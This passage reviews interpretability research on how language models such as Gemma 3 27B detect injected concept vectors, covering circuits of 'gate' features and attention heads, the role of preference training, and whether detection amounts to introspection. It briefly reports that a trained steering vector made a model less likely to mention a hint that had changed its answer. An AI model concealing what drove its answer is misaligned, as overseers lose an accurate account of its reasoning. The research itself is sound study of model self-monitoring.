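If a model detects injected concepts by a threshold on one direction, the vectors it detects, such as garlic, should lie farther along that direction than the ones it misses, such as silk. If detection depends on many directions, a vector's position along any one of them should leave much of the difference in detection unexplained.

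### How much does one direction explain?

Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They subtracted the average vector of the second group from that of the first to get a direction. They split each concept's vector into its component along this direction and the remainder, and replaced one part with the corresponding part of the vector for a random concept from the other group. They repeated the test with a direction from a regression that predicts detection rates from the vectors. The table gives the detection rates.

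| Direction and group | No swap | Component swapped | Remainder swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, detected concepts | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Difference of averages, undetected concepts | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |
| Regression, detected concepts | 65.3% | 49.6% | 31.6% |
| Regression, undetected concepts | 9.2% | 17.9% | 36.0% |

Swapping the component closed 47% of the gap between the groups, and swapping the remainder closed 38%. If only the first direction mattered, swapping the component would have lowered 66.1% to about 8.8%, and swapping the remainder would have changed nothing.

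Mixed results like these can occur even with a linear detector if its direction is badly estimated. In that case, a better estimate should bring the results closer to the linear prediction. The regression direction predicts detection better, but using it moved the results further from the linear prediction. The component along it closed only 28% of the gap, while the remainder closed 60%. This is evidence against the linear account, but it isn't decisive, because the regression direction is also imprecise when estimated from only 500 concepts in 5,376 dimensions.

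Moving an injected vector far enough along a single direction can still make the model report an injection about half the time. In one experiment, artificial vectors were placed along the line from the average undetected concept through the average detected one. Detection rose along an S-shaped curve and reached 50% slightly beyond the detected average, at 1.15 times the distance between the two averages.

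This direction doesn't seem to be about injections. Prompts about code, science and concrete objects have high projections onto it, while abstract concepts and questions about the model's own identity have low ones. When Macar and colleagues steered along it during ordinary prompts, Gemma became more enthusiastic and assertive and less cautious, but no more surprised. They then recomputed the direction from activations at layer 45, after the model had processed the injection for several layers. Steering along this version made the answers sound more surprised, so the layers in between may add information about novelty that the concept vectors lack.

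The researchers also tested how well they could predict detection rates for concepts left out of the fitting. The projection onto the difference of averages explained 30.9% of the variation (R²), a regression on the whole concept vector explained 44.4%, and a regression on 4,500 transcoder features from the layers after the injection explained 62.4%. The researchers take the increase as evidence of a non-linear computation that uses many dimensions.

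These figures support the linear account more than they appear to. A linear regression on the whole vector multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds the results, which is a projection onto one direction. The best single direction found therefore explains 44% of the variation, not 31%. Even 44% may be too low, because a straight line fits an S-shaped curve poorly. The 62% figure may also overstate the alternative's advantage, since the features come from layers 38 to 61, and the last of these are so close to the output that they may partly reflect an answer the model has already computed.

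Sorting concepts into detected and undetected depends less on the shape of the curve. The AUROC for this task was 0.82 with the difference of averages, 0.86 with the whole vector and 0.90 with the features. A single direction, the difference of averages, therefore achieves most of the performance, at least for this coarser question.

### Opposite injections

The test with opposite vectors doesn't depend on estimating a direction. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of detected concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors in each pair, once as A − B and once as B − A. Both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of undetected concepts.

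As derived earlier, a threshold on one direction can't respond to both a vector and its opposite unless rescaling interferes. Rescaling might let a long vector weaken the model's default "no" whichever way it points. But then pairs of undetected concepts should have triggered detection in both directions about as often as pairs of detected concepts, unless the differences between the undetected concepts were much shorter. A concept vector's length was only weakly related to its detection rate (rank correlation −0.15), so rescaling is probably not the main cause.

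Both vectors worked in a quarter of the pairs of detected concepts, so a one-sided threshold can't be the whole mechanism. In the other three quarters, at most one vector worked, which is what a linear detector would produce. These results don't show how often a one-sided threshold would still give the right answer.

A detector could also respond to both ends of a single axis. To look for other axes, the researchers removed the difference of averages from the vectors of detected concepts and found the three perpendicular axes along which what remained varied most. They labelled these casual versus formal, concrete versus abstract, and emotions versus careers. Injecting a vector in either direction along any of these axes triggered detection.

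This makes a single axis unlikely but doesn't rule it out. An axis midway between three perpendicular directions has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each, so a detector that used only this axis would respond to all three. The earlier test using vectors in every direction within a plane would settle the question.

### A default "no" that injection switches off

To find which parts of the network detection depends on, Macar and colleagues went through the layers after the injection one at a time and replaced each MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP lowered detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. That MLP was also the only component whose output clearly raised detection when copied from an injected run into a clean one.

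The researchers then used transcoders to split the MLPs into features, and ranked these by how strongly each one pushed the model's answer from "yes" towards "no". They call the top 200 "gates". The top-ranked gate, at layer 45, responds in ordinary text to tokens just before an emphatic "no", as in "oh no" or "can't say no". When Gemma reads the question about injected thoughts, this gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it.

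A single transcoder feature can't produce this pattern directly from the injected vector, because it can only rise or only fall as the activation moves along a line. Something earlier has to turn movement in either direction into the same signal. The researchers looked for features that grow with the injection and suppress the gates, which they call "evidence carriers". Each carrier responds to movement in its own preferred direction.

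Two carriers can work together like the pair of ReLU neurons described earlier. As a simplified example, let p be how far an injection moves the activation along some line, and let the two carriers compute a = ReLU(p) and b = ReLU(−p). The gate then computes ReLU(10 − 2a − 2b). Without an injection, the gate's activity is 10. If p is 4 or −4, it falls to 2. With many pairs of carriers, the same gate would respond to movement along many lines.

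#### What "ablating" a gate means

Gates are features that promote a "no" answer, and an injection suppresses them. Macar and colleagues ablated the gates in injected runs by resetting them to the values they have without an injection. This restored the push toward "no" instead of removing it, so detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the reverse test, they copied the suppressed gate values into runs without an injection, and the model claimed a detection in up to 25.1% of them.

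The researchers also chose the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes", using the same method as for the "no" features. Resetting these in injected runs had no meaningful effect, and neither did copying them into clean runs. The selection method alone therefore doesn't explain why the "no" features bring back "no". The model seems to report an injection mainly because its usual denial has lost support.

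The carriers are much more spread out than the gates. Resetting 441,000 of them, about 7% of the roughly 6.3 million transcoder features in these layers, lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. This was a smaller drop than resetting 200 gates produced. Copying all the carriers into clean runs raised detection only to about 10.5%.

There is good evidence that the carriers act through the gates. For six concepts, resetting all the carriers of the top gate roughly doubled its activity, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting just the strongest 5% also had a substantial effect, but resetting features with little predicted influence on the gate hardly changed it. The same happened for "trees", which Gemma detects in 97% of trials, and for "monuments", which it never detects. For monuments, the carriers apparently don't push the gate down far enough for Gemma to detect the concept.

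The top gate does not explain why the model detects some concepts and misses others. Its activity had a correlation of only −0.23 with detection, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The circuit explains how an injection can change the model's answer better than it explains why the model detects garlic every time and never detects silk.

The distributed account fits the early part of this circuit well, because a non-linear step combines evidence from a huge number of features. The circuit later narrows to a few gates that all push along the same line between "yes" and "no", so a probe that read this line would support the linear account.

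The circuit is also consistent with Godet's simpler explanation, in which steering weakens whatever answer the model would have given. The top gate responds to "no" in many kinds of text, so silencing it might also push the model toward "yes" on other questions. Applying the same interventions to unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no" would test whether these gates play a specific role in reports about the model's own state.

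### From "bread" to "yes"

Gemma detects "bread" in 91% of trials. To follow this concept through the network, Macar and colleagues calculated how much each feature contributes to the effect of the injection. Let s be the injection's strength, A a feature's activity, and L a measure of the answer, such as the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". A feature's importance is

(1/ΔL) ∫ (∂L/∂A) (∂A/∂s) ds

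where the integral runs from no injection to full strength and ΔL is the total change in L. The first factor inside the integral is the feature's effect on the answer, and the second is the injection's effect on the feature. Suppose the injection raises L by 6. If it also lowers a gate by 2 units, and each unit lost raises L by 1.5, the gate's importance is 3/6, or 0.5. A feature that reacts strongly to the injection but has no influence on the answer scores zero.

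At layer 37, the injected vector changes features about food preferences and meals, as well as others unrelated to food. These features influence the carriers in the next few layers. Some carriers are tied to a topic, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others serve many concepts. One carrier at layer 41, which normally responds to interjections and informal phrases, is among the strongest for bread, trees, monuments and constellations. The carriers' influence then converges on the top gate at layer 45. When that gate and others like it are suppressed, the model answers "yes" instead of its default "no".

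The ranking by effect on the answer and this calculation pick out the same gate, which is reassuring, but both use the same transcoders. The transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so their errors could affect both results.

### Naming the concept happens largely elsewhere

A model that denies detecting an injected concept can't be expected to name it, so Macar and colleagues measured naming separately by starting Gemma's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and letting the model fill in the concept. Gemma detected concepts best when they were injected in the middle layers, but its ability to name them kept improving as the injection moved towards the late layers. Success at detection and success at naming were positively correlated only for injections in the middle-to-late layers.

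Resetting the gates cut detection by about three quarters but lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model went back to denying the injection by default, yet it could often name the concept if the researchers wrote the admission for it. Resetting the carriers lowered naming further, to 38.3%. These early features therefore seem to contribute to both detection and naming, which then depend on largely separate parts of the network.

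A model may not need any mechanism for self-report to name an injected concept, since the injection can influence its answer directly when it continues a supplied opening. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gives an example from Mamba-3 and Nemotron, two models that use Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a running state. After the researchers injected "lightning" and supplied the opening, both models ranked "lightning" as the most likely next word. Without the injection, it ranked 18,967th in one model and 25,338th in the other. Across all concepts tested, the injected word came first in 49 of 101 cases for Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 for Nemotron. These results don't test detection, because the researchers had already written the "yes" in the opening.

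Other models show the opposite pattern. According to Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Qwen3-VL 8B reported 61% of concept injections but only 9% of random vectors, though it almost never named the injected concept. Its detection mechanism must therefore respond to some property that concept vectors have and random ones mostly lack.

The separation between detection and naming is evidence that they use different mechanisms, which is compatible with the linear account. Naming comes close to fitting that account, since a fixed vector enters the network and the final projection turns it into a word.

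### Gates and routers made of attention heads

In September 2026, Zou and colleagues objected that transcoders may not match the model's real computation and that a judge model may misread free-form answers. They therefore studied attention heads directly, using the task with ten marked tokens, in which the model answers with a position or "none". The visible text is the same with and without an injection, and only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't work out what happened by reading the prompt or its own reply.

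The researchers used three smaller models: Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Trials in which the model answers "none" become distinguishable from the others in the middle layers. Which position was altered becomes clear later, within a single layer. The researchers searched the middle layers for attention heads that affect whether the model reports a position, and all layers for heads that affect which position it reports.

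For the first search, they trained a mask to choose 32 heads that work together. They called these gate heads only because changing the heads' outputs changes whether the model reports a position. They are different from the gates in Gemma 3 27B, which are MLP features that promote "no". The table shows the effect of copying the gate heads' outputs between injected and clean runs, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions.

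| Model | "None" in injected runs | "None" after copying in clean gate outputs | Position reports in clean runs | Position reports after copying in injected gate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

The effects are large for 3% to 4% of a model's heads. In each model, 16 to 18 of the 32 heads that suppress a report are also among the 32 that produce one.

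To find the heads that select a position, Zou and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time. Replacing most heads made almost no difference, but one or two in each model had a clear effect. These "router heads" were all in the layer where the positions become distinct. After an injection, a router head at the end of the prompt attends more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected this attention to another position, Qwen's answer was the new position in 63% of trials and the real one in 2%. The figures were 70% and 4% for Llama, and a less clear 36% and 28% for Gemma.

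They also combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router's position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's position in 3% to 5%.

#### Is the report a direct translation of the injection?

Lindsey's fourth criterion for introspection excludes a model that turns an internal state straight into words without registering anything about it. Zou and colleagues tested for this by restoring the gate heads to their clean values in an injected run while keeping the injected router outputs. If information about the position led directly to the answer, the router heads alone should have produced a report. Instead, the models answered "none" in 54% to 76% of trials, compared with 24% to 38% in unmodified injected runs. Restoring the router outputs too raised the rate of "none" by only another 6 to 8 percentage points.

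The result rules out a path to the answer that depends on the router heads alone, but it is weaker evidence against direct translation in general. Suppose the model gives position 6 a score of 4 and "none" a score of 3, so it answers "6". Clean gate outputs might raise the score for "none" to 6 and leave the score for the position at 4. The model would then answer "none", even though the injection still translated directly into a score for position 6. Two simple translations, one for "something happened" and one for "here", would also be consistent with the result. Zou and colleagues call the evidence indirect.

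#### Why some concepts are easier to locate

The same study compared concepts that the models locate well with ones they locate poorly. An injection changes the score that a gate head gives an earlier token (the head's query times the token's key) by

Δs = (ΔK·q + K·Δq) / √d

where K is the key without an injection, ΔK its change, q the query after the injection, Δq the query's change, and d the number of entries in each. The first term is the changed key as the query reads it. Removing this term lowered accuracy more than removing the second one did, in every model.

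Changes of the same size in a key can have a large effect on the attention score or none, depending on their direction. If the query is (1, 0), a change of (4, 3) adds 4 to the score before the division by √d, while a change of (0, 5) adds nothing, although both have length 5. In the real models, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for the easily located concepts, but its effect on the score was 1.20 to 1.80 times larger. A similar pattern appeared in what the heads copied from the tokens they attended to, so how the heads read a change apparently matters more than its size.

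This part of the mechanism seems to depend on a few components of each gate head's output, but those components are not fixed directions. Zou and colleagues split each head's output into components and removed the five that came from the largest changes. For the easily located concepts, correct answers fell from 48% to 5% in Qwen and from 84% to 14% in Gemma, but only from 69% to 57% in Llama. Removing all the other components lowered these rates by at most four percentage points. The researchers calculated the five components anew for every head and every trial, whereas the linear account would need fixed directions that an experimenter could read in any prompt.

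The researchers also argue that the mechanism responds specifically to concepts, because random vectors of the same length produced no more position reports than clean runs did. But the comparison is uneven, because they had searched the vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the models located best and didn't select the random vectors at all. On harder concepts, which had still passed a first round of selection, Qwen was correct in only 1.7% of trials, close to its 0.8% for random vectors. The difference was clearer in Gemma, which was correct in 18.3% of trials with the harder concepts and none with random vectors.

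Another model, OLMo 3 32B, can apparently locate random vectors well. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, it found the altered sentence in 89.6% of trials, half of which used random vectors. Even if it found every injected concept, it must have found at least 79% of the random vectors. The injections covered whole sentences, and the model had to choose a sentence because "none" was not an option. Perhaps random vectors provide usable information about their position but rarely overcome a default answer of "none". If so, giving the smaller models gate outputs from a concept injection should help them locate random vectors too.

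### Do the two studies disagree about attention?

Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered for detection. For each of the 50 heads that seemed most influential, they trained probes to separate detected from undetected concepts, using activations from just before and just after the head adds its output. On average, adding a head's output lowered probe accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Ablating whole attention layers, one at a time, also had little effect on detection. This seems to contradict a study in which one or two heads can redirect the answer.

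Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Zou and colleagues altered one of ten tokens in a list and read the answer at the end of the prompt. Only attention moves information between tokens, so some heads had to carry the signal. In Lindsey's procedure, which the work on Gemma 3 27B follows, the injected vector is also present at the token where the answer begins, so the MLPs there can respond to it without attention. The question about injected thoughts also doesn't ask for a position, so the model doesn't need a router.

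The methods differ as well. A probe that compares detected with undetected concepts will miss a head that carries the same signal for both. Ablating one layer at a time will miss heads in several layers that can substitute for one another. The masks for gate heads covered four to eight layers at once and began to outperform random sets of heads only somewhere between 16 and 32 heads. Neither study found a single head that determines the answer to whether anything happened. The exceptions are the router heads, whose function exists only in the second task.

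Attention may also do more in Gemma 3 27B than the ablations suggest. When Macar and colleagues calculated each layer's contribution to the effect of an injection, the attention layers at 39 and 61 stood out for several concepts, and they say the role of attention remains unclear. Zou and colleagues did not study the MLPs. Their models may also have MLP features that promote "none" and become inactive once the gate heads deliver a signal.

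The injections also differed in depth, at layer 0 or 3 in the smaller models and layer 37 in the larger Gemma. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6, OLMo's accuracy at finding the altered sentence fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. They also found that strong random injections left a trace of their position in networks with random weights, even 256 tokens after the list had ended. A probe at that distance identified the right sentence in 21.5% of cases, compared with 10.9% without an injection. A router head may therefore only need to learn to read an existing trace.

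One experiment could test whether the two mechanisms are connected. Researchers could ask Gemma 3 27B the usual yes-or-no question but inject the concept only at earlier tokens, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did in a Qwen model. Attention would then have to carry the signal to the answer. If the gates at layer 45 still turned off, and restoring a set of attention heads to their clean values turned the gates back on, the heads and the MLP features would be successive stages of one circuit.

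## What do training and single added vectors contribute to detection?

In Gemma 3 27B, a huge number of evidence carriers feed a few gates. These gates keep the answer at "no" until an injection suppresses them. The process involves many parts of the network, but adding one vector can completely change its result, so the linear and distributed accounts are easiest to confuse here.

As a simplified example, suppose many components together compute a number S, which is 4 after an injection and 0 otherwise. The model's score for answering "yes" normally equals S, and the model reports an injection only if this score is above 5, so it never reports one. A vector that always adds 2 to the score would raise it to 6 with an injection and 2 without. A vector that doubles the effect of S would make the scores 8 and 0. Another might switch on an otherwise inactive component that passes S to the answer.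 Each of these vectors would let the model detect every injection without false alarms, although none carries any information about whether an injection occurred.

After computing S, the network may also write it along a fixed direction. A linear probe would then succeed even though computing S took many components, as with the sum of absolute values described earlier.

### Detection appears with preference training

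Macar and colleagues compared published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of training. After pretraining, and again after supervised finetuning on example answers, the model often reported injections, but its reports didn't distinguish injected trials from clean ones. False alarms fell to about zero only after the next stage, preference training, and the model still detected some injections.

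That stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference. It needs no separate reward model, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

To find out which part of DPO matters, the researchers trained LoRA adapters on the supervised checkpoint, using 5,000 preference pairs. The table gives the detection rate in injected trials minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

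| Training | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| None (supervised checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| Supervised finetuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| Another loss that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

Supervised finetuning on the same preferred answers didn't help, so seeing good answers is not enough. Shuffling the preferences, which keeps all the answers but removes the information about which is better, eliminated nearly all the benefit. Reversing the preferences gave the worst result, so training also has to favor the better answer.

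The contrast between preferred and rejected examples can matter in other tasks too. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct text from activations. Further finetuning on the preferred reconstructions alone brought marginal gains, much smaller than those from DPO.

The subject of the preference pairs mattered less. Training OLMo on pairs from a single domain gave between +3.8 points (safety) and +14.9 (multilingual tasks), and leaving out any one domain still gave at least +8.3. The model therefore didn't need examples about injected thoughts.

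Preference training may have mainly taught the model not to make unfounded claims. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reports detecting an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about the same share of trials with one, so it has no reliable default denial that an injection could suppress. The top gate also responds much more weakly to injections in the base model than in the finished one.

This would also fit Godet's explanation that injections weaken whatever answer a model strongly prefers. Detection would then seem to appear as soon as training made the model strongly prefer "no", even if it had learned nothing about its own activations. Asking each checkpoint unrelated questions whose answer is "no" would help distinguish the two explanations.

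Strong injections can garble the model's answers, and the judge counts garbled answers as failures to detect. This lowers the detection rate in injected trials without lowering the false-alarm rate, so the negative scores in the table don't necessarily mean that the model recognizes injections and denies them.

DPO doesn't produce detection reliably either. In OLMo, changing the setting that controls how closely the model stays to its frozen copy lowered the score from +14.4 to +5.8 at a lower value and −0.3 at a higher one. Even the best of these runs both detected and named the concept in only 7.0% of injected trials. Applying DPO to Gemma's base model gave +4.6 at best, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished model.

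Training can also make a model less likely to report what it detects. Weakening Gemma's tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

In a related experiment, Macar and colleagues trained five finished models on about 1,000 preference pairs that rewarded answers affirming some functional counterpart of human inner states over answers denying one. After this training, all five models were better at distinguishing injected trials from clean ones at moderate injection strength. Pairs that rewarded an emotional style caused many false alarms, and pairs that rewarded cautious wording had no effect. The improvement therefore seems to depend on what models learn to say about themselves, not just on a more expressive style.

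### A single vector that raises detection by 75 points

The same researchers trained a single vector to improve detection in Gemma 3 27B. They kept the model's weights frozen and added the vector to the output of one MLP in every trial. The training data covered 400 concepts, with equal numbers of injected and clean trials. The desired answer was "Yes, I detect an injected thought" followed by the concept in injected trials, and a plain denial in clean ones.

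They then tested the vector on 100 concepts it had not been trained on. At layer 29, the best position, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and produced no false alarms. The share of trials in which Gemma both detected and named the concept rose by 54.7 points.

The vector is identical in injected and clean trials, so other parts of the network have to supply the information that distinguishes them. This makes the result weaker support for the linear account than it first appears. The vector even helped when the injection came at a later layer, although it had acted before there was anything to detect. It resembles the vector that helps finetuned models describe many different habits but doesn't itself contain the descriptions.

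How the vector helps is less certain. Applying the model's final projection to the vector's effect in later layers reveals a general "yes" direction, most prominent around layers 33 to 36. A push towards "yes" could lower the evidence needed for a report, as in the simplified example. False alarms would stay at zero if clean runs were far enough below the threshold.

But the vector also changes which components produce the answer. Adding it suppressed the top gate at layer 45 and made features in layers 58 to 61 contribute more to the effect of an injection. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly amplifies components that already existed. They could test this by measuring how much the vector raises the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores in injected and clean runs. An equal rise in both would suggest that the vector simply shifts the threshold, while a larger rise in injected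 runs would suggest amplification.

The improvement did not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. In one test, the model had to say whether it had written an earlier answer or someone had inserted it. Adding the vector cut the detection of inserted answers from 36.3% to 16.1%. It also made the model less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer. The rate fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on one benchmark and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. The model's responses became about half as long in these tests, perhaps because the vector was trained on short, confident answers. Since the vector made the model worse at recognizing its own writing, it probably did not improve self-monitoring in general.

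### Training a detector directly

Supervised finetuning can produce detection when the examples include injections. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) finetuned seven models with LoRA adapters on 500 concepts. In half of the detection examples, they injected a concept and trained the model to name it. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the one injected. The rest had either random vectors or no injection, and the correct answer was that the model detected nothing.

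The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections on 121 new concepts and correctly named 71.2%. Without the training, it had detected 7.9%. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections after training, and DeepSeek 7B detected 50.0%. None of the seven models gave false alarms in the main test, though Gemma 2 9B had a false alarm rate of 4% to 6% in a separate test of different injection positions.

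Training Gemma 2 9B to detect injections lowered its accuracy on a school mathematics benchmark from 82.8% to 13.0%. Detection also didn't help the models resist an injection. When Rivera and Africa steered five trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave those answers more often than before the training.

#### Familiar directions or anything unusual

A general anomaly detector should respond to any activation that doesn't fit the context, whichever direction it has moved in, while a detector tuned to familiar directions should respond only to changes like those in its training. For example, if the usual activation is (0, 0) and all the training injections are close to (5, 0), a tuned detector could work by checking only the first number. It would then miss an injection of (0, 5), but a detector that measured the distance from (0, 0) would respond equally to (5,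 0) and (0, 5).

Rivera and Africa tested this by building vectors for the same concepts in different ways and scaling them to match the original vectors' average length. The table shows some of the results, along with the average cosine similarity between each method's vectors and those from the method used in training.

| How the vector was built | Similarity | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (used in training) | 1.00 | 89% |
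| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Detection rates closely follow how similar a vector's extraction method is to the one used in training, as expected from a tuned detector. But the training explicitly taught the models to deny detecting random vectors, so the results for those vectors can't show what the models would have learned otherwise. The first principal component may also represent the concept poorly, because the largest variation among the 17 differently worded prompts used to compute it may come from the wording.

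The detector works on new concepts, so it hasn't just memorized the 500 training directions. It generalizes possibly because all the concept vectors share a component. The researchers built each vector by subtracting the same average, taken over 152 everyday words such as "table" and "chair". The training vectors therefore contain, on average, whatever distinguishes a typical training concept from these words, and the model could learn to detect that. Subtracting this shared component before injection would show how much the detector depends on it.

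There is a theoretical reason to expect sensitivity to direction. If activations vary in a bell-shaped way, Rivera and Africa show that the best detector for a known vector v is linear, and that the strength of its signal is

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where α is the injection strength and Σ describes the ordinary variation of activations. If they usually vary by 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second, without any correlation, then injecting (2, 0) at strength 1 gives a signal of 1, while injecting (0, 2) gives 2. A push of the same size is easier to detect where activations normally vary less. The theory doesn't show that one direction is enough for every concept, though. With many possible vectors, the best yes-or-no detector has to combine their separate scores non-linearly.

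Another experiment found that the type of vector used in training matters. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. Training on concept vectors raised its average accuracy from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Training on random vectors raised it only to 14.9%, so learning to locate noise transferred poorly to concepts.

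Hahami and colleagues also report that training on this task helped the model tell which of two injections was stronger. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but chance is 50%, so the final average is not evidence of transfer. The best combination of layer and strengths reached 100%, up from 49.9%, so the model may have learned something that helps only in some settings.

#### Turning different vectors towards one direction

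Rivera and Africa injected a vector at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B and followed its effect through layer 41, the last layer. At each layer, they subtracted the activation in a clean run from the activation in an injected run. They averaged the differences at layer 41 over the training concepts and called the result the detection direction.

For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity between the difference and this direction rose gradually from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41, so vectors that had pointed in different directions came to have similar effects. Some convergence is unavoidable because the model has to begin similar answers for all of them, but the gradual rise suggests that no single layer causes the convergence.

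Interventions on attention support this. Disabling the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed detection by less than 3%. With "anger" injected, the researchers' measure of detection was 0.723. Resetting the attention outputs at layers 29 and 30 to their values without the injection lowered it to 0.535. Resetting them at all layers from 29 to 41 lowered it to 0.393, close to the 0.348 measured without the injection.

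The researchers next tried to predict the difference at layer 41 directly from the injected vector v, using an affine map

Δ = Av + b

where A is a matrix that can rotate and stretch v, and b is a constant vector. They fitted the map on 140 concepts. On 28 others, its predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the real differences, compared with 0.44 for a version that could only rescale v. The later layers therefore change the direction of the injected vector as well as its size.

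Using b alone gave only 0.31, but b is probably not the best constant prediction. The detection direction is also a constant, and it had a similarity of about 0.75 with the differences for new concepts. The map may therefore improve less on a good constant prediction than it does on b alone.

To test the prediction causally, they added the predicted vector to a clean run at layer 41, skipping the layers between 28 and 41. The probability used to measure detection was 0.503, compared with 0.502 after a normal injection at layer 28. Adding the original concept vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, and noise of the same length gave 0.309. The measure is about 0.35 even in clean runs, so these values are not rates of reported injections. The test shows that the map captures what is needed to produce the answer. But layer 41 comes just before the output, and for "anger" the predicted vector strongly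 promotes the word "Yes" and suppresses "No", so adding it may supply the answer itself more than evidence for it.

The map also shows how a distributed process can look linear from outside. Suppose the answer depends on the projection of Δ onto some direction w. Then

w·(Av + b) = (Aᵀw)·v + w·b

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Since Aᵀw is a fixed vector, the result depends on the injected vector only through its projection onto one direction. Many layers of processing could thus act like a single linear detector for all the vectors that the map describes.

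However, the map can't describe clean runs unless b is zero, because Δ is zero by definition when nothing is injected, but the map gives b. A nonzero b may therefore reflect a non-linear response to the presence of an injection. It could make both an injection and its opposite detectable. For example, if (Aᵀw)·v is 1, w·b is 4 and the threshold is 2, then v scores 5 and −v scores 3, while a clean run scores 0. Injecting the opposites of the training vectors would show whether the trained model behaves this way.

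### Does training reveal an ability or install one?

Hahami and colleagues write that training "unlocks" a latent capacity. Singh and colleagues object to this kind of inference because finetuning may create a mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general ability.

The best evidence for a hidden ability comes from experiments without training. For example, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues brought out a hidden signal by changing the prompt. The gate heads that Zou and colleagues found can likewise suppress information about a position.

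The 75-point gain from adding a constant vector must depend on computations that Gemma's existing weights can perform, because the vector has only a few thousand numbers and can't compare injected with clean activations by itself. A LoRA adapter spread across the network can learn new computations. The one-billion-parameter Llama model needed such an adapter to rise above chance on average, so its success is much weaker evidence that it could already detect injections.

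Even the constant vector doesn't prove that Gemma already had an unused detector, because adding a constant can make a neuron respond to inputs it previously ignored. For example, ReLU(p − 5) is 0 whether p is 0 or 4, but adding 3 to the input makes the outputs 0 and 2, so the neuron now distinguishes the two cases. Training the same kind of vector in Gemma's base model, where the gates respond weakly, would help show whether the vector depends on the circuit that developed later.

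Rivera and Africa think their training redirected an existing process. An affine map predicts the effect of an injection almost as well in the original Gemma 2 9B (similarity 0.79) as in the trained version (0.83), but the effect it predicts for the original model doesn't trigger detection in the trained one. The original model therefore already transformed injected vectors in a regular way, but it may not have used the result to detect anything, since a network could carry any concept through its layers just as regularly.

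A model can contain information about its own state without being able to report it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pain state that changed a model's behaviour and could still be decoded where the answer forms. Without training, the model reported pain barely more often than in matched controls, in one case by 2.2 percentage points. After training, it named the state without error. Since the information was already present, training may well have created only the model's ability to report it.

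## Is noticing an injected concept introspection or ordinary anomaly detection?

The circuit that detects injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B has a huge number of parts, which supports the distributed account but doesn't show that the model introspects. A spam filter can also combine thousands of features in several steps without introspecting. In May 2026, Singh and colleagues argued that the evidence so far fits a simpler explanation, in which models react to anything irregular and report it. They also argued that no purely behavioural test could establish whether a model is introspecting. Whether it is depends on how it produces its report, and two different mechanisms can produce the same report.

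### How much can an outsider work out?

Their first requirement is privileged access. Let t be the text a model reads, h its activations on that text, and y the correct answer to the question about its state. The activations should reveal much more about the answer than the text does:

I(t; y) ≪ I(h; y)

where I is mutual information in bits. Suppose an experimenter injects a concept in half of all trials and never changes the prompt. Someone who reads only the prompt learns nothing about whether there was an injection, so I(t; y) is 0. The activations settle the question, so I(h; y) is 1 bit.

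Now suppose that y is a label, 0 or 1, which the experimenter computes from the model's activations on a sentence. Both labels are equally common, and in 90% of cases the label matches whether the sentence describes something moral. A reader who judges only the morality of the sentence then has

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

of information about the label, more than half of the total, without any access to the model.

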